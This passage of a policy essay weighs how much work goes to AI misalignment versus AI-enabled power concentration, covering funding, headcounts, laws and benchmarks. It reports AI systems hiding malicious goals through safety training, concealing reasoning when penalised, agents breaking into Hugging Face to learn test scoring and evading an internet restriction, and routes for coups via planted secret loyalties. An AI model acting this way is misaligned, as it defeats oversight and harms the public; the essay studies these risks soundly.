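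Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, takes a broader view, arguing that power over AI depends on control of finance, chips, cloud services and technical standards as well as ownership of the models. A country such as Spain or Chile could use AI everywhere and still have little say over the terms. Herrera's framework is also untested. He calls the central danger "structural misalignment", by which he means that investment and infrastructure grow out of step with institutions and public benefit. A publication count based on searches for "misalignment" could easily put this paper in the wrong field.

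Some people who used to concentrate on alignment policy have also shifted their focus. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes a growing set of proposals for spreading AI's benefits and keeping individuals economically relevant, instead of strictly controlling a few powerful systems. He thinks the proposals are promising but will meet political resistance. Companies expect to earn more from AI that works without people, citizens may prefer a comfortable income to a demanding role alongside machines, and governments would rather keep AI where they can control it.

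Leicht's last point is a reason to doubt part of premise 2. Governments may take up AI because it is powerful, and then try to secure that power for themselves. An official who moves from industrial policy to AI would be counted as working on the subject even if she were trying to secure that power for her government. His account also shows that alignment policy and work on distribution can compete for the same people. If researchers leave the first for the second, political work grows and misalignment becomes more neglected, as the argument from future crowding predicts.

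### How much of the growth followed ChatGPT?

| Actor | Before ChatGPT, or earliest figure | Latest value | Issue addressed | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 38% more concerned than excited, December 2022 | 52%, June 2026 | AI in daily life | None |
| Local voters in the US | No comparable count | 40 of 41 ballot measures went against the industry, November 2026 | Data centres | Some bans and building halts; other votes advisory |
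| AI campaign networks | Neither of the two main networks existed | At least $117 million spent in the 2026 elections | Whether to regulate AI, and at which level | No new federal law from the election |
| Competition authorities | Google search case, filed in 2020 | FTC report on three partnerships, January 2025 | Market dominance | None from the report; ban on exclusive deals for Gemini from the older case |
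| Labour legislators | EU proposal and New York City law, 2021 | EU deadline, December 2026; California ban, September 2026 | Automated decisions about workers | Yes |
| Hollywood writers | No contract terms on generative AI | Contract of September 2023 | Jobs and pay | Yes, for studios that signed |
| Foundations | $27 million fund, 2017 | $500 million promised over five years; first $8 million from shared fund, May 2026 | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | None |
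| Scholars | MIT task force on work, 2018 | MIT centre on inequality and work, 2025 | Jobs and wages | None |

The timing evidence that ChatGPT had an effect is strongest for public concern. Campaign spending also followed public attention, but indirectly. Legislators responded to public concern by proposing rules, and companies responded to those proposals by funding candidates. Activity among foundations and scholars was already growing, and ChatGPT probably accelerated it.

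Some binding results came much faster than others. The Google case took almost five years from filing to remedy, and the EU's rule on dismissals took five years from proposal to deadline. The screenwriters had their contract ten months after ChatGPT's release, and voters could block a data centre at the next election. The fast results came from people who could already act through a union or a local ballot and who knew exactly what they stood to lose.

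A campaign to limit the influence of AI companies would usually need the slower institutions. If it began in 2023 and moved at the pace of the Google case or the EU directive, its first enforceable results would come around 2028. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives by early 2031, in which case some of this work could come too late even if it succeeds. Anyone who had drafted a proposal or filed a case before the public became alarmed would have a considerable head start.

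## How much of that attention reached AI-enabled power concentration?

Published figures suggest that only a few per cent of that attention reached AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations working on the problem in 2025, and even fewer doing so full time. It also knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. More people and money have arrived since then, but mostly from the AI safety community. Little of either seems to have come from the unions, competition authorities and campaign groups that took up AI's other political effects.

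### Which work counts

How many people we count as working on this risk depends on how narrowly we define it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a strict definition, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that used AI to drive out its rivals and triple its prices would not meet this definition, but it might if it became rich enough to ignore the governments that regulate it.

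Many experts use a much wider category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, combines "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" in a single risk. As evidence of centralisation, participants pointed to the share of the S&P 500 stock index made up by its ten largest companies, most of which are now AI companies. They also worried that poorer countries would fall behind richer ones that own the AI infrastructure. Someone who used this category to count experts concerned about unchecked power would include many who were thinking of inequality.

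The specialists also disagree among themselves, as Hadshar described in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*. Some worry about one person or a handful taking control, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some expect the culprit to be the head of an AI company, and others expect a head of state. Some think economic forces could empower a few people without anyone intending it.

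Hadshar noted that people often work on measures that help with only one of these dangers. For example, a rule about who may command military robots does little about a company that grows richer than most countries. Counting everyone who works on power concentration therefore overstates how many people work on any particular route to it.

### The money and the people

The $4 million round was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which took applications in 2024 and funded 13 projects. At $150,000 per person-year, the figure used earlier for Humanity AI, $4 million pays for about 27 person-years, or nine people for three years.

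Not all of these people would be working on AI-enabled power concentration, but three of the projects clearly address it. One team planned an index of how AI helps to concentrate power under every kind of government, including mature democracies. Another planned to review surveillance laws and emergency powers for weaknesses that could let someone abuse them. Formation Research, a small start-up, proposed to forecast how power structures might become permanent.

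Other grants are further from the problem. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, planned a system that pays publishers when AI companies use their data. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup planned to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. The Center for AI Safety received money to seek proposals for safeguards that users could not easily remove from openly published models. These projects could help spread power more widely, but they relate only indirectly to a permanent seizure of power. The fund seems to have spent much of its money on related problems, even though it was created for this one.

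A narrower round followed in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* asked applicants to focus tightly on that topic and not on AI safety, existing inequality or technology policy in general. Longview, which advises donors and makes grants, expected most grants to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. It also offered to support individuals, typically for about three months, while they moved into the field. Applications closed on 2 July.

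The call didn't include a total, but ten grants of $1 million a year would pay for about 67 people, enough to more than double the field. Longview thought hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly occur within five years, so it preferred projects that would produce something useful in months.

Comparing specialist grants with Humanity AI's promised $500 million gives a rough estimate of the relevance share. The table assumes Longview's round will total $20 million, which is a guess.

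| What we count as relevant | Relevant money | All money counted | Relevance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's round | $4 million | $504 million | 0.8% |
| The same, plus Longview's round | $24 million | $524 million | 4.6% |
| The same, plus an eighth of Humanity AI's money | $86.5 million | $524 million | 16.5% |

The last row is a generous estimate because it assumes that Humanity AI will keep giving an eighth of its money to work like that of AI Now and TechEquity, and that all such work bears on unchecked power. Even so, the share is below 25%, the break-even figure in the earlier example.

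Counting people gives a result similar to the middle row's. Humanity AI's money could support about 670 people a year. Three dozen specialists working alongside them would make up about 5% of the total.

These figures leave out governments, universities, and the private funding that 80,000 Hours mentions without giving an amount. They also leave out the $117 million that AI campaign networks spent on the 2026 elections, and counting it would lower the share. The break-even figure depends on totals that nobody knows. Still, the share would have to be several times the middle estimate for the growth of political work to give much support to premise 3, that enough of that work will address AI-enabled power concentration.

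### Where the newcomers came from

The specialists' backgrounds also matter, because the future crowding argument predicts that newcomers will come from outside the AI safety community. The organisations that 80,000 Hours lists as active in the field or interested in it include Forethought, the Institute for Law & AI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Apollo and Redwood are best known for studying AI systems that deceive or disobey their developers. Longview and Coefficient Giving, which fund people moving into the field, also fund work on misalignment.

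The start-up Formation Research is an example of how people might come to work on AI-enabled power concentration. According to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, its team chose the subject after comparing projects by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and after finding a timely idea that suited them. With help from Davidson and others, they produced what they describe as the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The *Alfie Lamerton* page on the website of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists the founder's interests as AI-enabled coups, totalitarianism and power concentration.

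These people learned about the problem from others in their community, before anyone had used AI to escape all checks on their power, and none of them seem to have needed a public outcry to notice it. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which existing work makes a field grow. If work on power concentration continues to grow this way, an early start is worth much more than is assumed in the argument from future crowding.

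Recruiting from AI safety can also reduce work on misalignment, because a researcher who learns to detect planted loyalties may do so instead of studying accidental misalignment. But each person who moves adds proportionally more to the smaller field of power concentration than they take from misalignment.

The journalists whom the Future of Life Institute funded did come from outside AI safety, and Longview wanted applications from former military officers, civil servants, economists and legal scholars. Its round may have changed who works on the problem. But these people would be responding to an offer of money from specialist funders, whereas the argument predicts a spontaneous political response.

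### What the specialists have worked out

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is probably the most influential work on sudden seizures of power. A coup has usually needed many people to take part or at least stay out of the way, though the active force can be very small. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups like these succeed by persuading or intimidating other forces, or by acting before anyone understands what is happening.

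AI could reduce even the need for passive cooperation. In an automated military coup, robots and other AI systems would do the work of the soldiers, and a small group could gain control of them in several ways:

- The chain of command could be faulty, for instance if a government trained military systems to obey the head of state even when an order was illegal.
- Someone could plant a secret loyalty in the systems before the armed forces bought them. If companies used those systems to build the next generation, the loyalty might pass on to their successors.
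- A country or company with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over many military systems at once.

This turns a vague fear about powerful people into separate problems that someone could fix. A legislature can write rules about the chain of command, and engineers can test systems for planted loyalties. But it remains unclear how likely each route to concentrated power is. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours considers those examples basic and easy to detect. More thorough tests might keep detection easy in later models.

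Power could also concentrate more slowly, through economic growth. In theory, a country or company with exclusive use of the best AI could grow faster than everyone else until it owned almost everything. 80,000 Hours points out that it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and keep its own factions from copying the strategy against each other. These difficulties make the scenario less likely than it looks from a simple projection of growth rates.

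Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment is only partly relevant, because it also covers outcomes in which all people lose control. So not everyone who studies gradual disempowerment should be counted as a specialist in power concentration.

Even the basic descriptions need much more work. Hadshar found surprisingly little analysis of how powerful people might interfere with the public's ability to understand events, or how anyone could stop them. She thought such interference might become irreversible early, since people who can't work out what is happening would struggle to prevent anything else.

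### What new laws and company rules cover

New AI laws could reduce the risk even if few people specialise in it, but California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover a bloodless takeover. The law, which was enacted in September 2025, sets binding rules for developers of the most capable models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. One of these is a model evading the control of its developer or user, but none is a developer using a model it controls to take over the state. A violent takeover might still qualify under another heading.

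SB 53 may still help. It requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. 80,000 Hours recommends transparency and whistleblower protection as safeguards against power concentration. But the protection covers reports of catastrophic risks, as the law defines them, and of violations of SB 53 itself, so an employee who found that her company's chief executive had planted a secret loyalty in a model might have to rely on other laws.

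The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar gap. Signing is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Power concentration is not among the four, though these signatories must also consider whether other serious risks apply.

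Legislators in both places thus addressed loss of control explicitly and power concentration at most incidentally. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if governments took up AI's political risks and left misalignment to specialists.

Some developers have their own rules on power concentration. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude is supposed to refuse even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using them to erode participation in civic processes.

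A company can change rules like these whenever it wants, and they may not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Longview therefore wants developers to publish the specifications of models they build for governments, armed forces or their own internal use, and has invited proposals on how to do this.

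### Do models refuse to help people take power?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested how 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to requests for help gaining or removing power. Most of the researchers work at the University of Buenos Aires or the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, a sign that interest in the problem has spread beyond a few American and British organisations.

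They wrote 576 requests, split equally among three kinds. In the first, the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone. In the second, the user wants someone else to lose power but would gain none themselves. In the third, power grabbing, the user would gain power by taking it from someone else. The settings ranged from workplaces to governments, and those who stood to lose power ranged from an individual to a whole society. The researchers also wrote 192 control requests that wouldn't change anyone's power but might make a model refuse for other reasons.

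Each model received each request once. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60 answers.

The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power and 23.6% of requests to grab power from someone else. All 24 models followed this order. The rate for power grabbing is higher than the other two combined, so combining a gain with someone else's loss seems to prompt additional refusals. Refusals also rose as more people stood to lose power, from 13.8% of attempts to take it from an individual to 41.3% of attempts to take it from a society.

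Models were most reluctant in the cases closest to a seizure of power, which is reassuring, but they still helped with almost 59% of attempts to take power from a society. Refusal rates for power-related requests ranged from 1.0% for the most compliant model to 35.1% for the least, so someone who planned to take over a country could use the most compliant one.

A higher refusal rate would not necessarily be better, because a democracy needs people to run against sitting presidents, and they are also trying to take power. The requests didn't specify any means, so the test can't distinguish models that block illegitimate plans from those that discourage ordinary ambition. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent only a single message, whereas a real plot would probably take many conversations.

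The test leaves out the people specialists worry about most, such as a president or chief executive with a private version of a model. That person could train the model to help with anything. Refusals by public models do not protect against them, although those refusals could make it harder for an outsider to catch up.

In a second experiment, Martorell and colleagues changed the nationalities of the user and the target. The models were less likely to refuse a request that would weaken someone from the United States or one of its allies than one that would weaken someone from China or one of its allies. The difference was at most 1.7 percentage points, and the models' country of origin did not explain it.

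In a third, the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests about power but rose by only 43% for control requests. This result is also relevant to misalignment, because a misaligned system seeking power might try to get help from other AI systems.

### Does general work already help?

All these counts may be too low if they ignore people who protect democracy in general. 80,000 Hours says that, considered broadly, much of the work of governments, lawyers, academics and civil society helps prevent more moderate concentrations of power. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and democracies rarely decline gradually into dictatorships. People who strengthen the courts or the electoral system may help keep both rare, even if they never think about AI.

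Existing law also gives people some means of resisting AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) finds elements of a response in the EU's data protection, competition and platform work rules, and in its AI Act. On this view, the remaining task is to connect them. A company is less likely to gain unchecked power over people affected by its AI system if they can understand the system's decisions, negotiate conditions, switch to another provider or obtain a review.

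Some of the money for broad AI issues supports work related to AI-enabled power concentration. The Ford Foundation lists a $500,000 grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology for advocacy on civil rights and civil liberties. Limits on surveillance that protect protesters today could later prevent a government from using AI to monitor every opponent.

Funders disagree about how much this kind of work helps. The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that would simply reinforce existing ways of limiting power, and wanted new approaches to the problems AI creates. Longview accepts defences that aren't specific to AI, because many checks and balances apply generally, but it warns that AI could put them under extraordinary pressure.

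That pressure is the best reason to doubt that general work is enough. Laws that protect soldiers who refuse unlawful orders, or officials who report what they have seen, are useless if machines have taken over their work. To restore that safeguard, a legislature might have to require military systems to refuse unlawful orders, or agencies to keep their AI agents' records for a court or inspector to examine.

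These reforms raise problems that a constitutional lawyer could not solve with existing doctrine alone. An AI system might receive an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to strike down. Obeying may do permanent damage before a judge rules, but refusing means that a machine has overruled an elected official based on its own legal prediction. Longview asked for work on this choice. A president might also get the power he wants through a lawful order, and an AI system that only follows the law would then help him.

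General work should therefore count for something, but less than its size suggests. Even a small weight could change the comparison. In the earlier example, people had put 50 units of work into power concentration and 1,000 into misalignment. If decades of general work on courts and elections counted as another 2,000 units for power concentration, one more unit would already achieve about twice as much on misalignment.

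But that would be an argument from present neglectedness, so it does not support the forecast of future crowding. Misalignment would need a similar allowance for decades of research on computer security and reliable software.

### Work that serves both risks

Testing models for hidden objectives is among the clearest examples of work that helps with both misalignment and power concentration. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and studying the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

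The experiment was about misalignment, but an auditor could use the same methods to look for a loyalty that a chief executive had planted. However, the company controls access to the training data and the model's internal workings, and its leaders may be the people the auditor suspects. 80,000 Hours gives insufficient access as one reason that secret loyalties might be hard to find even if detecting them turns out to be technically easy. A law that guaranteed auditors this access could help the study of power concentration more than another improvement in detection.

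Better security inside AI companies also helps with both risks because it makes models harder to tamper with during training. But security that prevents theft also slows the spread of the best AI to other companies and countries, which could concentrate power somewhat. 80,000 Hours thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. Longview raises a separate concern that a government could use measures such as logging a developer's training runs to take control of how companies train their models.

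Alignment work that also helps with power concentration could easily do more to crowd that field than the political work of voters, unions and foundations combined. In the case where only 2% of the 20,000 units of political work are relevant, power concentration gets 400 units, against 5,000 for misalignment. If a tenth of the misalignment work also protects against secret loyalties and tampering, it adds 500 units. That brings the total for power concentration to 900, and its lead in neglectedness falls from 12.5 to 1 to about 5.6 to 1. Most alignment researchers wouldn't have to change fields for this to happen.

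### Who should work on it now?

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most people not to work on it directly. The field has few jobs, and 80,000 Hours doesn't yet know of projects it would confidently send large numbers of people to. It says that working on the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to do so. It advises others to keep the risk in mind so that they don't increase it by accident, especially if they work at an AI company or on AI policy.

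A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving was more eager for people to join. In a comment on Hadshar's post, the grantmaker considered the risk at least as great as that of an AI takeover and wasn't sure that the community's traditional focus on misalignment had held up. The grantmaker hoped "an order of magnitude more people" would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, but expected the first 50 to have a difficult time because so much of the problem still needed defining.

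Both positions imply that the field needs people who can work out what others should do before it can make use of many more people. Ord's estimate of the multiplier is highest for this kind of early work. Even if the grantmaker's hope comes true, the field will have only a few hundred people. In the earlier example, relevant work on power concentration had to grow more than a hundredfold before crowding favoured work on misalignment, so a tenfold increase would be far too small.

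80,000 Hours warns that making power concentration more salient will also bring it to the attention of people who want power. This could give them ideas or make them seize power before a rival does, so rapid growth in the field would not automatically make the world safer. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and focusing on audits and transparency rules rather than detailed accounts of how someone could take over, which an aspiring autocrat could use as a plan.

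## Did misalignment stay specialized and short of people?

Misalignment work has mostly stayed specialized and short of people. The number of full-time technical AI safety workers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to about 600, and governments, universities and AI companies now employ many of them. But the field is still small, and a good deal of the new effort goes to failures that customers would notice anyway. The prediction is most doubtful if we count AI labour. In August 2026, researchers reported that AI systems had outperformed experienced people's ideas on several well-measured alignment problems, at a fraction of the cost.

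### What the headcounts include

In his 2022 profile of existential risks from AI for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on those risks, two thirds of them on technical research. His estimate, which is the usual baseline, left out people still training for such work and people working on AI ethics more broadly. His 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to 1,500, which is too wide to calculate a precise growth rate.

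80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites a 2025 analysis that counted about 1,100 people. Its author made a similar count for 2022, which allows a fairer comparison. The number of technical workers rose from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. Better searching probably explains part of the non-technical increase. Organisations that already existed in 2022 employed about 290 of the 500, so either they nearly tripled their non-technical staff in three years or the first count missed many of those people.

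These totals cover more than misalignment. The non-technical total includes 15 people at AI Now, whose main concern is corporate power. The technical total includes Formation Research, the start-up that works on secret loyalties, and a few firms that defend AI systems against attackers.

The 2025 analysis also counted only organisations that its author recognised as working on AI safety, so it missed academics who do similar work under another name. Its figures for the groups it included were rough. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 rather than the 10 listed. The analysis listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

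AI companies may account for the largest gap. The analysis listed 85 technical safety workers across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from about 620 to about 910, an increase equal to about two years of growth at the field's long-run rate of 21% a year.

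| When | People | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 300 | Hilton's estimate of direct work on existential risks from AI, about 200 of them technical |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | Staff at AI safety organisations, about 600 of them technical |
| March 2026 | About 373 | Olson's count of full-time safety staff at four AI companies |
| Current guess by 80,000 Hours | A few thousand | Work on all major AI risks |

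Each estimate covers a different group, so together they don't form a single growth trend. The best evidence of growth is that the number of technical workers doubled between the two counts by the same author. In the earlier worked example, total work on misalignment grew fivefold by the deadline. At 21% a year, that would take a little over eight years, so with a 2031 deadline there would be considerably less work on misalignment than the example assumed.

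Publications are even harder to count, because researchers use "alignment" to mean several things. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings: reliably doing the task given, not worsening harmful trends in society, and not working towards outcomes people would reject, such as AI taking control from them. A search for papers on alignment would therefore find work on making an image model write accurate captions alongside work on preventing an AI takeover. AI governance at least has a crude measure in the number of researchers who list it as an interest on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

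### Applicants outnumber supervisors

Funding for work on misalignment has also grown, even as donors rushed to the political issues. Hilton put spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020. By 2026, grantmakers specialising in AI safety were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, probably more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. This covers policy as well as technical research, but it is more than the $100 million a year that Humanity AI's foundations have promised for all five of their areas.

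Many people also want to join the field. Fellowships that train AI safety researchers may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which is more than everyone in the 2025 count, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. About 80% of pre-2025 participants in MATS, one of the best-known programmes, went on to work in AI safety, though the share may be lower for other programmes.

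The field is short of experienced people. A new researcher may need someone to point out, for example, that her experiment cannot distinguish an honest model from one that has recognised that it is being tested, and few people can do this well. Because organisations have too few supervisors, they hire only people who can already work independently and reject many others who might have learned to. The field is also short of grantmakers. Only a few dozen people worldwide do this work for AI safety, and they miss promising projects because they lack time to assess them.

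This supports Feng's point that money moves faster than skilled people. It also changes career advice. However small the field, someone adds little by taking a fellowship place that a nearly identical candidate would otherwise have filled. A professor who could supervise six researchers adds much more.

### Governments and universities

State bodies that did not exist in 2022 account for about 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest, with about 75. It grew out of a taskforce that the government founded in 2023 with £100 million. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to control them. It also works on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so only part of its budget goes to work on misalignment.

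The institute's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work specifically on alignment. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. At the rate used earlier, $150,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 130 person-years, several times what the Future of Life Institute's $4 million round could fund on power concentration.

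About 125 people in the 2025 analysis, roughly a fifth of the technical total, work in university groups, including those at Berkeley, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Peking University. The true number is probably higher, for the reason already given. So work on misalignment is no longer confined to a few nonprofits in the effective altruism movement. Legislators have also addressed it in the loss-of-control clauses of new AI rules. But the technical work still requires years of training in machine learning, so it remains more specialised than campaigning against a data centre.

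### What companies have a reason to fix

A common objection to the predicted shortage of people is that companies will solve misalignment to sell their products, since nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that a sophisticated system might hide its goals, so a company could sincerely want a safe product, test it, and still release a dangerous one.

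Existing experiments show parts of this problem. Anthropic researchers trained models to have simple malicious goals and found that the models could keep those goals through standard safety training while appearing harmless. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for thinking about misbehaviour in its written reasoning, the model sometimes hid the thoughts and misbehaved anyway. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how often such goals would arise by accident. But they suggest that a company that rewards a model for appearing well behaved could get that appearance without fixing the fault.

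Jha and colleagues' three meanings help to identify what the market pays for. An airline whose chatbot invents refund rules will complain, so developers have a strong reason to make models reliable at their tasks. But the airline cannot detect a model that behaves perfectly until it has an opportunity to escape human control. Making models reliable can even conflict with preventing takeover. Reducing invented answers makes a product more useful, but someone concerned about takeover may object to making a possibly misaligned system more competent without other precautions.

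Critch forecast similar unevenness in 2020. He expected companies to pay for interpretability, which had about 120 workers in the 2025 analysis, more than half of them at Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire. He expected agent foundations to stay neglected, and in the same analysis it had eight workers, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had closed its technical programme. These headcounts fit his forecast so far, but they can't confirm his scores.

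Companies do some misalignment work for reasons other than sales. Anthropic's studies of models that conceal their goals have no obvious customer, and its leaders would be among the first people harmed if its systems turned against them. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) reports that people who work on AI safety generally rank Anthropic highest for the resources it gives to making AI go well, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba lowest. If that ranking is right, much of the misalignment work done by companies depends on the beliefs of a few companies' leaders, and could shrink if those leaders left or a rival pulled ahead.

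In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligent systems. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Some members continued similar work elsewhere in the company, but the episode is a reason to discount promised resources until they are used.

Commercial growth also creates competition for staff. The research group Epoch AI studied job advertisements at leading AI companies and found an increase concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Advertisements show hiring plans rather than actual employment, but an engineer who could test a model for hidden goals could also take one of these jobs.

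### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, so it was misalignment in the ordinary sense, even if the agents were seeking a better score rather than control of the world.

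OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, OpenAI said it would stop most work in which its most capable models used tools, after another agent had evaded an internet restriction. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

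The last decision partly supports the commercial objection. An agent that exceeds its instructions is bad for customers as well as dangerous, and here OpenAI gave up a product launch. But OpenAI could act only because it could see how the agents behaved. A model that exceeded its authority only when nobody was testing it might have reached the market on schedule.

Concern also spread well beyond safety teams. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which about 1,337 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. The signatories included senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. They outnumbered the safety staff in Olson's count by more than three to one, though the two groups of companies differ. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh,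 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that competition could make it harder for developers to prioritise safety.

Most of the people who signed the letter presumably returned to the same jobs, many of which involve making AI more capable. Olson's count predates the attack, so it can't show whether the companies hired more safety staff afterwards. The incidents certainly caused delay, which helps both fields by leaving more time for work before their deadlines.

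The effort that followed may also have gone more to security than to alignment. Security limits what an agent can do, for example by cutting its internet connection or recording every command it runs. Alignment concerns what the agent would try to do if those limits failed. Better containment might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face without changing the agents' willingness to attack. Companies with an urgent problem will naturally turn to security engineers, because there are many of them and they could start next month, much as antitrust lawyers can start on an AI merger.

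Demand for security was strong before the attack. In a recent analysis, nearly half of the AI company positions on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills, while specialised AI security groups employed only about 20 of the 600 technical workers counted in 2025. Some work, such as research on AI control, falls between security and alignment. It assumes that a model may be misaligned and looks for ways to get useful work from it without letting it do serious harm. This reduces the danger from misalignment, but alignment research is still needed because a containment method may fail against a much more capable system.

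New grants can be just as mixed. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the AI company's model-training service. It suggests work on how alignment fails and on making models better at defending computers than at attacking them. The company said it was offering the grants to mark the release of its own open models, so we shouldn't attribute them to the Hugging Face attack.

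### Automated alignment researchers

The number of people working on misalignment may no longer be the right thing to count. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train a model to misbehave less, which is a common kind of alignment work. All three authors had links to Anthropic or Berkeley, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

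They chose ten failures that public tests already measure. Seven are mainly product faults or openings for misuse: flattery, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, invented facts, social bias, privacy violations and false confidence. The other three (deception, power seeking and exploiting loopholes in a goal) are closer to what people fear from misaligned AI. For each failure, the agents worked on an openly available model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial systems.

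Each run began with a review of published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the others' results, propose a training method, and write a short paper explaining it before testing it. Another copy of Claude checked the method for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.

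The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares from each test and then takes a root. A method that left the model no better on just one test therefore scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by perfecting the model on an easy test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

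For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. These checks matter because a model can learn to pass particular tests without behaving better elsewhere, as happened when the agents optimised for a single test.

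For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. The participants covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in AI model fees, not counting the hardware used to train the small models. Eight hours of a person's work cost $1,200.

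Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents tested and revised about 150 methods. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible methods far more cheaply than people can. In other runs, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results, so a shortage of experienced researchers may now matter less for this kind of work.

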